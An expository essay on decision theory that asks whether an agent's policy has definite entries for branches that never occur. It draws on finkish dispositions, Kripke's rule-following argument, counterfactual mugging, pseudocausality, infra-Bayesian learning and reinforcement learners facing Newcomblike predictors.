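The philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample in 1994. A live wire is disposed to pass current to any conductor that touches it. Martin imagined a device that detects the touch and makes the wire dead before any current can flow. Until then the wire is live, but current would not flow if a conductor touched it. A disposition is *finkish* if its trigger would remove it before it could take effect. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird 2007) retells David Lewis's example of a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The paper adds a household example, a fire that could burn the building down if it got too hot, with a heat detector that would set off a sprinkler first.

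Other cases leave the disposition in place but block its effect. If the detector drops steel plates around the fireplace instead of dousing the fire, the fire is as dangerous as before but cannot spread. Philosophers call such a block a mask or an antidote. The analysis also fails in the opposite direction. An iron pot with a grenade attached is not fragile, but it would break if struck.

People can be finkish about threats. Suppose a woman sincerely intends never to pay a blackmailer, but receiving a letter would destroy her resolve. One might say that she is disposed to refuse and would nevertheless pay. Her *policy* has only payment as its entry for the letter, because that is what she would do after receiving it. A competent blackmailer will also look at what she would do and will send the letter. The puzzle about finks therefore leaves her entry determinate, but it shows that someone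 can learn a good deal about her character and still get the entry wrong.

Handfield and Bird would probably deny that she is even disposed to refuse. They argue that a thing lacks a disposition if the fink is part of the thing itself. If the sorcerer enchants the glass so that it hardens on impact without his help, the glass no longer seems fragile. They also describe a pile of uranium with moderating rods that drop in when radiation rises. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the system of uranium, rods and fail-safe mechanism isn't. The woman's disposition to refuse would then depend on whether her nerve fails because of something in her or because of something external, such as a nervous lawyer who talks her out of refusing. Michael Fara disagrees, and thinks an object can have both a disposition and an internal mask that blocks it.

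A fink removes a disposition when its trigger arrives. In the transparent boxes case, the disposition remains but prevents its own trigger. Because the agent is disposed to take both boxes when it sees the million, the predictor leaves the box empty. An observer might never see either disposition at work, but striking the sorcerer's glass would not break it, whereas showing this agent a full box would lead it to take both.

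A perfect predictor makes the conditional "If the agent saw a full box, it would take both" harder to interpret. The conditional is true if we keep the agent as it is and imagine that somebody else put the million in the box. If we instead assume that the predictor is still right, a full box means that the agent would leave the $1,000, so we have to imagine an agent with a different policy. Only the first reading gives this agent's entry for a full box, and the predictor needs that reading too. If the agent is a program, we can remove the ambiguity by giving it the message "the box is full" as input.

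Some entries may be only probabilities. Alan Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* describes dispositions that a thing has even though it might not display them when triggered. A person inclined to pay Omega may have such a disposition. They might pay nine times in ten, with no further fact about which times. Omega could then be right about the 90% and still have nothing definite to predict about this particular toss.

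### Kripke's rule-following argument

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more general doubt in 1982, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates the argument with a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" the person has always meant *quus*, an operation that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person had done before fits both operations. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

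An observer of Omega lacks the agent's answer on tails. Kripke's sceptic claims that even an observer with complete knowledge of a person's past behaviour and state of mind would find nothing that fixes the rule. If the sceptic is right, the problem goes beyond missing data.

A natural response is that the person was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that people have dispositions for only a finite range of sums, because some numbers are too long to take in during a lifetime. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only beyond that range. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass on Earth is also disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it will never get there, so a person's dispositions might likewise extend to enormous sums. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas a person who could handle the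 enormous sums would need something like a brain the size of the universe. The objection is that the extended dispositions don't exist, not just that nobody knows what they are, according to an endnote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.

People also make mistakes. Someone who answers 456 when asked for 189 + 277 was in some sense disposed to give that answer, but presumably still meant plus, for which the right answer is 466. Martin and John Heil proposed that the person has the disposition to answer correctly and that a fink or mask interfered with it. Handfield and Bird accept this explanation when a sudden noise caused the mistake. They reject it when the person forgot to carry a digit in a quiet room, because the failure then comes from inside the person.

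Lewis argued instead that the person more likely meant addition than quaddition because addition is more natural, whereas quaddition follows one rule for small numbers and another for large ones. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Still, an observer relies on something like Lewis's idea whenever they prefer "she pays when Omega asks" to "she pays when Omega asks, except on Thursdays".

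Kripke's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that an agent is updateless than to the claim that it would pay. An updateless agent follows a rule over an open-ended range of problems, many of them too complicated for it ever to consider, and the sceptic can offer rival rules that agree on all the manageable ones. A request for $100 is a single case that most people can easily handle, and we can ask whether a person would hand over the money without first settling which rule the payment follows. But an unexpected refusal could be a slip by an updateless agent or correct conduct under another theory, and the sceptic denies that any fact decides between these.

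### Does a physical thing compute one function?

The case for programs assumed that the observer knew which program the agent was running. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that physical facts don't settle which program that is. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. For 2 + 2, ours shows 4 and the foreign one shows –4. If the minus sign means the same abroad as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, they run the same algorithm and display the answers differently. MacAskill holds that there are only the two physical processes, with no deeper fact about which description is correct.

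He questions the link between the agent and the predictor. Whether the two run the same function may depend on how someone interprets the symbols, and if it does, so does the theory's advice to take one box. He adds that on most accounts of physical computation, a great many processes run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its decision.

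Among defenders, Yudkowsky and Soares remain agnostic about what computations ultimately are and treat talk of a shared function as a convenience. Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, says that other decision theories face the same indeterminacy, and that updateless theory can avoid much of it when the problem supplies a complete tree of possible moves for a single player. Another reply is that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations a brain performs needs a fact of this kind anyway. This gives them a reason to hope for a good account of computation, but it doesn't provide one.

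The mathematician Stuart Armstrong makes a more practical proposal in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026). He gives up on deciding whether two algorithms are "really" the same and asks whether one can be translated into the other. Let *f* and *g* be functions, let σ be a reversible relabelling of inputs, and let τ be a reversible relabelling of outputs. The two are isomorphic if

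τ(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(σ(*x*))

for every input *x* under consideration. For the calculators, σ leaves the sums alone and τ adds or removes the minus sign, so the calculators are isomorphic whatever the sign means abroad. Armstrong's agent acts only on a match that it can find, check and exploit, and nobody has offered one between a person's brain and the US economy.

He recommends finding such matches by the ordinary methods of engineering. Identical code on two machines computes the same function unless something like a hardware fault or a timing difference interferes. Two sorting programs can differ internally and still return the same lists. When the internals are hidden, one can try many inputs, especially any that seem likely to make the two processes diverge, and provisionally treat the processes as equivalent over the range tested. Kripke's sceptic would point out that agreement over that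 range is compatible with any number of quus-like functions that differ outside it.

Armstrong's formula is also very easy to satisfy when there are few inputs and outputs to compare. With one input and one output on each side, some relabelling will match an agent's payment to the position of a light switch. The further requirement that the two would have varied together rules out the light switch, but we can't check that requirement from one occasion.

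MacAskill's objection is weaker against the claim that there is a fact about the missing entry itself. However one interprets the minus sign, there is a fact about which marks would appear on the foreign calculator if someone pressed the keys for 2 + 2. Similarly, there can be a fact about whether an agent's hand would move towards its wallet, even if there is no fact about which algorithm would move it. Omega only has to predict the movement. The objection still counts against the stronger claims that Omega and the agent share a function, or that this function is updateless.

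### A button never meant to be pressed

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, has given two examples in which the missing entry is doubtful for a different reason. She gave them while comparing updateless decision theory with her own framework, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in which an agent forms hypotheses about which computations the physical world is running.

In one example, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. The agent may not choose at random. Omega puts a million dollars in the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent takes one box, because its policy specifies a choice for each button and it gets the million only if both choices are to take one box.

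An agent of Kosoy's kind that intends to press A has to consider what it would do after pressing B. It may regard whoever pressed B as "not really me" and therefore as unpredictable. If it can't rely on that other agent to take one box, leaving the $1,000 after A may gain it nothing, so it might take both. Kosoy calls the policy "ill-defined off-policy", meaning that it doesn't properly specify what the agent would do in situations that the agent's own choices exclude.

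If the agent is a program, an observer could try to settle the question by running it. If the program's input includes a record of its past actions, the observer can supply a false record saying that it pressed B and see what it does next. But the unaltered program never presses B, so it may conclude that its memory is faulty, and its next output will then show how it deals with a faulty memory. The observer could instead change the code so that the program does press B, but then the output comes from a different program. Omega's rule doesn't specify which of these tests counts as "the scenario in which you pressed B", and the two may give opposite answers.

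Game theorists have the same problem with the parts of a strategy that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the conventional interpretation of a strategy doesn't match the way game theorists use it. A plan of action need not cover what the player will do after departing from it. He endorses reading an equilibrium strategy as the player's plan together with the considerations that make it a good one. On that reading, the entry after B could describe what others expect of a player who has pressed B, which need not be a fact about the player.

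Kosoy's other example uses something the agent sees instead of something it does. A light shows green or red, the agent presses A or B, and then it faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box if the agent would take one box after green and A, or would take one box after green and B. The light is always red. An updateless agent adopts the policy "one box on green, both on red". With the usual amounts and a perfect predictor, it sees red, finds the box full and leaves with $1,001,000, while an observer sees only that it takes both boxes.

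An agent of Kosoy's kind might take both boxes on either colour and leave with $1,000. If it remembered a green light, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong and have to revise all of them, including its belief in Omega's arrangement. The entry for green may well exist, and an observer could find it by showing the agent a green light, but the agent would then no longer believe it was in Kosoy's problem. An agent that learns from experience ordinarily has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. An updateless agent instead keeps giving weight to the plan it made for green, even though green was never going to appear.

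### The mugging with a digit of pi

So far the missing branch could have occurred. In *logical* counterfactual mugging, Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that neither it nor the agent has worked out. Suppose it uses the twentieth decimal digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. The digit is 6, so Omega never asks, and the branch in which it would have asked is logically impossible.

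Martín Soto explains the difficulty in a 2023 draft, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. With a real coin, Omega can run the agent's algorithm on a different observation and see how it reacts. This creates no contradiction, because the coin could have landed the other way. With the digit, Omega can tell a simulated agent that the digit is odd, but the agent may calculate it, get 6 and realise that Omega's statement is false. It might then conclude that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would have to alter the part of the agent's thinking that calculates the digit, and Soto knows of no principled way to identify that part.

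The choice of method can change the answer. Suppose an agent calculates the digit when Omega asks for payment and pays only if the digit is even, which would mean that Omega's message is false. If Omega merely sends the message and lets the simulated agent calculate, the simulated agent gets 6 and pays, and the real agent receives $10,000. If the digit had been odd, the agent would have calculated that and kept its $100. If odd and even are considered equally likely beforehand, the policy has an expected value of $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. If Omega also makes the simulated calculation come out odd, the simulated agent refuses, and the policy earns nothing.

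The program therefore has a definite output for the message "the digit is odd", and anyone can find it by running the code. Whether it also has a definite output for the case where the digit is odd is a separate question. If the agent can't calculate the digit and believes Omega, its output on the message is a reasonable guide to what it would do in that case. But if the agent calculates the digit itself, running the code on the message doesn't reveal what it would do in the impossible branch.

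Another participant in the discussion objected that some part of the computation must calculate the digit, so altering it makes sense in principle. That may be so, but the alteration has to stop somewhere. Changing one digit while leaving the agent's other mathematical beliefs alone makes its beliefs inconsistent, and how it acts will depend on which of them it happens to consult. The same participant suggested treating the agent's result as an observation that could be mistaken, so in the missing branch the agent has miscalculated. Such a branch is possible, but the entry then describes an agent whose arithmetic has failed.

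Philosophers disagree about whether anything can have a disposition with an impossible trigger. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan have argued that some things do, and Vetter argues against them in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*. She does so partly to defend the view that dispositions explain what is possible, which rules out dispositions towards the impossible. If she is right, an agent cannot be disposed to pay if an even digit is odd.

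### What no interaction can distinguish

Suppose the agent is physical, the branch is possible and chance is the only source of doubt. A theorem about environments shows that experiments from the outside can reveal little about whether an unrealised outcome was already fixed. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, defines an environment as a system that responds to an agent's actions by moving between hidden states with given probabilities, and that sends the agent observations. Two environments are *equivalent* if they give the same probabilities for what the agent will see next, whatever policy it follows and whatever has happened so far. An agent in one of two equivalent environments could never work out which one it was in.

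Armstrong's example amounts to a visitor who opens one of two doors, left or right, and finds a red or a green ball. In one environment, a separate coin toss decides the colour behind each door. In another, a single toss decides both, so the colours always match. A visitor who opens one door has an even chance of finding red in either environment, so the two are equivalent. But they differ in what the visitor would have found behind the unopened door. If the visitor finds red on the left, the probability that they would have found red on the right is one in the matching environment and one half in the other.

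A stricter condition, which Armstrong calls *counterfactual equivalence*, separates these two environments. He imagines several agents who share the same random outcomes, so that any two who take the same action in the same state on the same turn get the same result. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent if these agents could not tell them apart even by pooling their observations. If one agent opens the left door and another opens the right, they find red on the left and green on the right a quarter of the time with separate tosses, but never with a single toss.

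Armstrong then proves that, for any finite number of turns, every environment is counterfactually equivalent to one in which chance only selects the starting state and everything afterwards is deterministic. In that version of the two-door environment, both balls are in place before anyone arrives, so there is a fact about the colour of the ball behind the unopened door. In the original, one can suppose that a ball's colour is not settled until someone opens its door, so there is no such fact. Visitors cannot tell which environment they are in, however many visits they make and even if they share the same chances.

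The theorem is about environments, and Armstrong doesn't apply it to agents' policies. But an experimenter's environment can include an agent, so the comparison also applies to the guard at the gate if he decides by tossing coins. One guard tosses two coins at dusk and writes in a notebook whether he will open the gate on green and whether he will open it on red. Another waits until the lamp lights and then tosses a coin. Both open the gate on half the green nights and half the red ones, so someone would have to look for the notebook to tell them apart, because no record of lamps and gates would be enough. On a green night, the first guard has a definite entry for red, while the second would have had only an even chance of opening on red.

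## Can repeated trials bring out the missing branch?

The guard who saw a green lamp tonight will be back at the gate tomorrow, and the lamp may then turn red. If a branch has probability *p* on every trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When Omega tosses a fair coin, five tosses give an observer a 97% chance of seeing at least one request for $100. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that would take both boxes is shown a full box in only 1% of rounds. An observer would have to watch 299 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing the agent take both when the box is full. For the same chance of seeing the blackmailer wrongly expect a refuser to pay, which has a probability of 0.0009, the blackmailer would have to assess the same refuser about 3,300 times. The bomb in the left-hand box would require about 3 ×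 10²⁴ trials. If the predictor never errs, a branch that requires an error has zero probability and won't occur in any number of trials.

Seeing every branch takes longer than seeing a particular one. If ten lamp colours are equally likely each night, an observer needs 29 nights on average to see them all, and 51 nights for a 95% chance of doing so. With a hundred colours, the average is 519 nights.

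### What the count assumes

The formula gives the chance that a branch appears. To learn a policy from what the agent does in that branch, the observer must also assume that the policy stays the same across trials and that no trial affects another.

If the agent chooses at random, seeing the branch once is not enough to reveal its policy. An agent that refuses Omega one time in ten still has nearly a 5% chance of paying 29 times in a row, and Omega needs about 58 coin tosses to make 29 requests.

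The guard's response to tonight's lamp may also depend on all the earlier ones. For example, he might open on red the first time, but never again if that night ends badly. Each new night then adds more entries to his policy than it reveals, as with Zambrano's umbrella carrier. If we assume that his policy stays fixed, there are only two entries to learn, one for each colour.

That assumption is reasonable for a guard who follows a rule book. It is less reasonable for counterfactual mugging, where the dispute is about how the agent answers an Omega that will never return. An agent that meets Omega every day never faces that one-off request, because each request is part of a series, which may give the agent a different reason to pay.

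### Paying for a reputation

Suppose that Omega comes back every day and predicts the agent's answer from its record. Omega treats the agent as a payer until it refuses once, and after that never rewards it again. When the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 now and keeps every later round worth $4,950 in expectation instead of nothing. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, so that a dollar in the next round is worth γ dollars now, a dollar in the round after that γ², and so on. The later rounds are together worth

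4,950 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 4,950 × γ / (1 − γ),

which is more than 100 whenever γ is above 100/5,050, or about 0.02. An agent that values tomorrow's dollar at three cents should pay.

The threshold is the same if Omega is more forgiving and looks only at the agent's answer to its latest request. A refusal then costs the agent $10,000 on every heads until the next tails, when the agent can pay and restore its standing. The $100 saved equals the expected discounted loss when the discount factor is 100/5,050.

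If Omega bases its predictions on an agent's record, paying now brings the agent money in later rounds, so causal, evidential and updateless agents all pay. They all refuse in a round that everyone knows is the last, because a good record can't earn anything after it. Even the updateless agent refuses then, since the plan that looks best from the start includes refusing in the last round. An observer could therefore watch the whole series without finding a round in which updateless and updateful agents act differently.

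*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a similar point about learning programs in repeated social dilemmas, where the discount factor and the program's memory determine whether cooperation can last. A program with no memory can sustain only what it would do in a single round, while one bit of memory can be enough for cooperation. If the game's threshold is 0.5 and an experimenter sees cooperation at a discount factor of 0.6, they have measured the threshold rather than a property of the learning algorithm. Likewise, repeated payments to Omega at a discount factor of 0.9 show only that the discount factor is above the 0.02 threshold for paying.

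The theories diverge again if Omega ignores the record and reads only the agent's code. Before each toss, Omega runs the program on the request for that round, and it pays out on heads according to the result. A causal agent refuses every time, because Omega would read the same code tomorrow whether or not the agent paid today. An updateless agent pays every time, including in the last round. It is less clear what an evidential agent would do. If it is unsure of its own code, paying today is evidence that it will also pay tomorrow and that Omega expects this, so it may pay in every round but the last.

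An observer can use this difference only if the agent is almost certain about how Omega works. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later rounds are worth $44,550 to an agent with a good record, so a causal agent should pay if it sees even a 0.23% chance that Omega is keeping a record. Resetting the agent between rounds, which is easy with a language model, erases its memory, but it can still suspect that someone else remembers the earlier rounds.

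### When a wrong forecast comes to light

So far the agent has known the rules. An agent that has to learn the best policy from experience faces a further difficulty, because the world may treat it as though it had a worse policy than it has. If its own conduct never contradicts that treatment, more rounds will not help it. *Pseudocausality* is the condition that excludes such problems. To test a problem for it:

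1. Take the best policy.
2. Take a worse policy, and list every history that can occur when the agent follows it and the predictor forecasts it.
3. Look in that list for a history in which the best policy would have acted differently.

The problem is pseudocausal if step 3 succeeds for every worse policy. If several policies tie for best, only one of them needs to pass. Suppose an agent follows the best policy but the predictor mistakes it for an agent with a worse one. In the history found in step 3 for that worse policy, the agent does something that the forecast ruled out. The condition requires that a misprediction have some chance of being exposed in this way.

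Counterfactual mugging meets the condition. The best policy is to pay, and the only worse one is to refuse. A refuser gets nothing if the coin lands heads and refuses to pay if it lands tails. A payer would act differently after tails, so an Omega that mistook a payer for a refuser would have a one-half chance in each round of seeing the agent pay and discovering its mistake. The blackmail of the stock-trading program also meets the condition. A program that would pay finds the virus and pays, while a program with the better policy would refuse after finding it.

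The transparent boxes with a perfect predictor fail the test. In the notation used here, one/both means taking one box on seeing a full box and both on seeing an empty one. The best policies are one/one and one/both. An agent with either of the worse policies, both/one or both/both, always sees an empty box. The both/one agent then takes one box, as one/one prescribes, and the both/both agent takes both, as one/both prescribes. Each of the best policies therefore agrees with a worse policy on every choice that an agent with the worse policy actually makes.

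A perfect predictor would not confuse the policies one/both and both/both. But an agent that is still learning cannot assume the predictor is perfect, and an agent with the policy one/both could find the box empty and take both boxes in every trial without contradicting the forecast "both/both". An observer with the same record could not tell which of the two policies the agent had either.

Changing the predictor's rule removes the problem. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty only if the agent would take both *on seeing it empty*. The best policy is now both/one, and an agent with that policy finds a full box and collects $1,001,000. An agent with the policy one/one also finds a full box but leaves the extra $1,000. Agents with the policies one/both and both/both find an empty box and take both, where the best policy would take one. Every worse policy therefore leads to an observable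 action that the best policy would not take in the same situation, although the predictor is as accurate as before.

The failures have a common cause. An agent that leaves the $1,000 makes a good situation slightly worse so that the situation will arise, and a false forecast keeps the agent out of it. Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position if the driver never errs. If she wrongly leaves a payer in the desert, the payer gets no chance to pay. Blackmail differs because an agent that refuses it makes a bad situation slightly worse so that the situation will seldom arise. A false forecast then puts the agent in that situation, where it can refuse.

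### Learning against the worst forecast

Pseudocausality comes from *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. One of its developers is Kosoy, whose examples of ill-defined policies came from a later branch of this work.

An infra-Bayesian learner leaves open the probability of each forecast Omega might have made, where an ordinary Bayesian learner would assign one. It calculates each policy's expected loss under every possible forecast and judges the policy by the largest of these losses. A history in which the learner's act contradicts the forecast counts as impossible in the theory and adds nothing to the loss.

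The table applies this to one round of counterfactual mugging. The loss is how far the agent falls short of $10,000, the best result available.

| Agent's policy | Omega forecasts payment | Omega forecasts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | $5,050 | $5,000 | $5,050 |
| refuse | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The agent's loss is how far it falls short of the $10,000 prize. If Omega expects a payer to pay, the loss is zero on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If Omega expects the payer to refuse, the loss on heads is $10,000. On tails, paying contradicts the forecast, so that case adds no loss and the average is $5,000. A refuser whom Omega predicts correctly gets nothing on either result, a loss of $10,000. Paying has the smaller worst-case average loss, so the learner pays, as an updateless agent does.

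The same method goes wrong with the transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. The policies one/one and both/one each have a worst-case shortfall from $1,000,000 of the full $1,000,000, because the predictor may leave the box empty and the agent then takes only that box. For one/both and both/both, the worst-case shortfall is $999,000. The learner therefore takes both boxes when it sees an empty one. It has no reason to prefer either response to a full one, because one/both and both/both get the same score, even though one/both would bring it $1,000,000 and both/both brings it $1,000.

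One objection is that the designers build the desired result into the method. They want the learner to disregard histories that contradict the forecast, so they assign those histories the best possible value, which makes a worst-case rule ignore them. Early versions of the theory did this rather crudely, by sending the agent to an imaginary state of infinite reward called Nirvana. In later versions, the probability of a contradictory history vanishes, so the imaginary reward is unnecessary. This is less arbitrary, but the designers must still specify which histories count as contradictions.

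### A predictor that sometimes errs

A small error rate is enough to make the transparent boxes pseudocausal. Suppose that with probability *e* the predictor fills the box for an agent that would take both from a full box. Consider an agent with the policy one/both that the predictor keeps treating as both/both. In each round the box is empty with probability 1 − *e*, the agent takes both, and nothing contradicts the forecast. With probability *e* the box is full, and the agent leaves the $1,000. The wrong forecast therefore survives *n* rounds with probability

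(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The trial-count formula also applies to the agent's side of the problem. With an error rate of 1%, a wrong forecast has a 37% chance of going undetected for 100 rounds and a 5% chance of going undetected for 299. With an error rate of one in a million, it takes about three million rounds to bring that chance down to 5%.

The learner's best policy now depends on how many rounds it expects. Losses are measured against $1,001,000, the most it can get in a round. With an error rate of 1%, both/both has a worst-case loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 a round, however long the series. In a single round, one/both has the same worst-case loss, so the learner is indifferent. Over two rounds, the worst-case average loss for one/both falls to 0.99² × $1,000,000 = $980,100 a round. Over 1,000 rounds it is about $37,000, which happens if the predictor misjudges the agent in roughly 100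 rounds and predicts it correctly in the rest. The agent would lose more if the predictor made more misjudgements and they all went unexposed, but that would be much less likely. As the series grows, the worst-case average loss approaches $1,000, the smaller sum that the agent leaves behind.

### What the theorem promises

A general theorem covers every pseudocausal problem with finitely many possible observations and a fixed number of steps per round. Let L\* be the lowest expected loss per round that any policy achieves when the predictor forecasts correctly. When the rounds repeat forever, the lowest worst-case loss an infra-Bayesian learner can achieve approaches L\* as its discount factor approaches 1. By the same theorem, if the worst-case loss of a learner's policies approaches this minimum as the discount factor rises toward 1, their loss in the actual problem also approaches L\*.

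The worst case cannot be better than L\*, because the correct forecast is always among those the learner considers. The rest of the proof shows that any excess loss above L\* disappears. Suppose the agent follows the best policy in every round. Pseudocausality guarantees that any treatment that gives the agent a loss above L\* in a round has some chance of leading to a contradiction there, so it avoids one with probability at most *a*, for some number *a* below 1. If this treatment occurs in *m* rounds, the probability of avoiding a contradiction in all of them is at most *a*ᵐ, which is close to zero when *m* is large. When *m* is small, those rounds hardly change the average loss of an agent that cares about the distant future.

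An infra-Bayesian learner that considers the right hypothesis and is patient enough will thus do about as well in repeated counterfactual mugging as an updateless agent that knew the rules from the start, even if Omega reads only the learner's code. The theorem doesn't cover a one-time offer. It also assumes that each round starts afresh, so nothing the agent does in one round can ruin later ones.

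Kosoy leans towards the view that a learning agent shouldn't be expected to solve problems that fail the condition. As with the light that is never green, the agent would have to keep a hypothesis that its own observations had ruled out. Others hold that a good learner ought to solve these problems. An agent following Kosoy's later framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, would leave the $1,000 in a simple repeated version, although the framework departs from updateless theory in more complicated cases.

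### Where ordinary learners settle

Standard *reinforcement learning* programs, which adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, do not share this guarantee. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out which policies one common type, the *value-based* learner, can end up with when rewards depend on its policy as well as its actions. Such a learner keeps an estimate of the reward that each action brings in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by trying another.

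In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the probability *q* with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. A full box is worth 10 and the visible sum is worth 5. Taking one box then brings 10*q* on average, and taking both brings 10*q* + 5. The average reward from the whole policy is

*q* × 10*q* + (1 − *q*) × (10*q* + 5) = 5 + 5*q*,

so the best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But whatever *q* is, the learner finds that taking both brings 5 more than taking one. It shifts towards taking both, *q* falls, and its rewards fall with it.

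Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the best-looking action almost always, it can settle only on a *strongly ratifiable* policy, meaning one under which no alternative action looks better while the agent follows it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always to take both boxes, which brings a reward of 5. The estimates for untried actions become accurate only if the learner never stops exploring. If it stops, the actions its policy uses must still look equally good, but those it never uses may look better. Any policy without randomness meets this weaker condition, including always taking one box, so a learner that stopped trying both boxes early enough could stay with the better policy.

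Forced exploration makes the agent do what it would otherwise never do, but in this problem it leads the learner away from the best policy. It doesn't help an observer much either. When a random number generator makes the agent take both boxes, the observer sees what follows from the act but not what the agent would have chosen. The paper gives a practical example of the same limitation. A self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which. Such a trial may well favour careful driving. If the company then makes every car careful and other drivers hear of it, they may cut in front of the cars far more often than they did in the trial. The trial leaves out this effect of a *policy* of careful driving because it measures only the effect of driving carefully on a given day.

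Much also depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot surprise it by randomising. Taking one box is then regularly followed by the larger reward, so almost any sensible learner comes to do it. An observer who saw only the final behaviour of two programs running the same algorithm might credit one with a sophisticated decision theory and the other with a naive one.

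In repeated counterfactual mugging with an Omega that reads code, a value-based learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on paying. After tails, it loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. It receives the $10,000 in other rounds, after heads, when it makes no choice, so it has no action to credit for the reward.

Some learners never settle, so the observer's assumption of a fixed policy fails. In the problem Death in Damascus, Death predicts how likely the agent is to be in each of two cities and chooses where to wait accordingly. The only ratifiable policy is to pick either city with equal probability. A learner that always favours one action, apart from rare exploration, cannot follow this policy, so its favoured city keeps changing. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's own probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss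 worth −10. In five runs with an exploration rate of 1%, the learner kept switching between the three moves, staying with each for longer as play went on. They suspect that its long-run frequencies never converge, but could not prove it. An observer who saw only a late stretch of "rock" might mistake it for a permanent policy.

### The first infra-Bayesian programs

Infra-Bayesian learning remained almost entirely theoretical until Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working program for simple problems. Their Newcomb's problem has $1 in the visible box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent picks a probability *q* of taking one box, and a predictor of accuracy *A*, between 0.5 and 1, reads that probability. The predictor forecasts one box with probability

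*q* × (2*A* − 1) + (1 − *A*).

A perfect predictor thus forecasts one box as often as the agent takes it, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 guesses at random. If the predictor's accuracy is *A*, always taking one box earns 10*A* on average and always taking both earns 10 × (1 − *A*) + 1, so one box is the better choice when *A* is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the program took both boxes below that point and one box above it, earning the best possible average reward at every accuracy tested.

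However, the program did not learn from the repetition. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they state that there is nothing to learn in this setting. The result shows that the program can calculate the best policy when it knows the rules. The theorem concerns an agent that does well over many rounds without knowing in advance how the predictor will treat it, and the experiments did not test such an agent. They also did not include counterfactual mugging or the transparent boxes, where the agent's response to an observation matters.

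The program did learn in another experiment, which has no predictor. Each run offers two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worse case, while the Bayesian agents it was compared with started with a probability. The table gives the results for the Bayesian agents that always pulled the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets over a run than it would by following the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

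| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian program did as well as a Bayesian program with the right expectation and far better than one with the wrong expectation. Its caution reduced its reward where most worlds were safe. Each pull of the worse arm there lowers expected reward by 0.4, so a median regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls.

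A cautious agent of this sort avoids the branch that an observer would need to see. In a typical safe run, the program pulls the worse arm over and over, leaving almost no evidence of how it would act after a string of good results from the other arm. The trial-count formula treats *p* as a property of the coin or the lamp. But when the agent's choices determine which branches it reaches, *p* depends partly on its policy, and an agent that expects a trap can keep *p* close to zero however long it is observed.

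## Do copies of the agent supply the missing branch?

An agent that expects a trap can avoid a branch for as long as an observer watches, unless someone else decides what the agent sees. Suppose someone makes ten exact copies of the guard, posts each at a separate gate, and lights a lamp of a different colour at each gate. An observer can then see all ten entries of the guard's policy in one night. With a single guard and one lamp whose colour is chosen at random each night, this would take about 29 nights on average.

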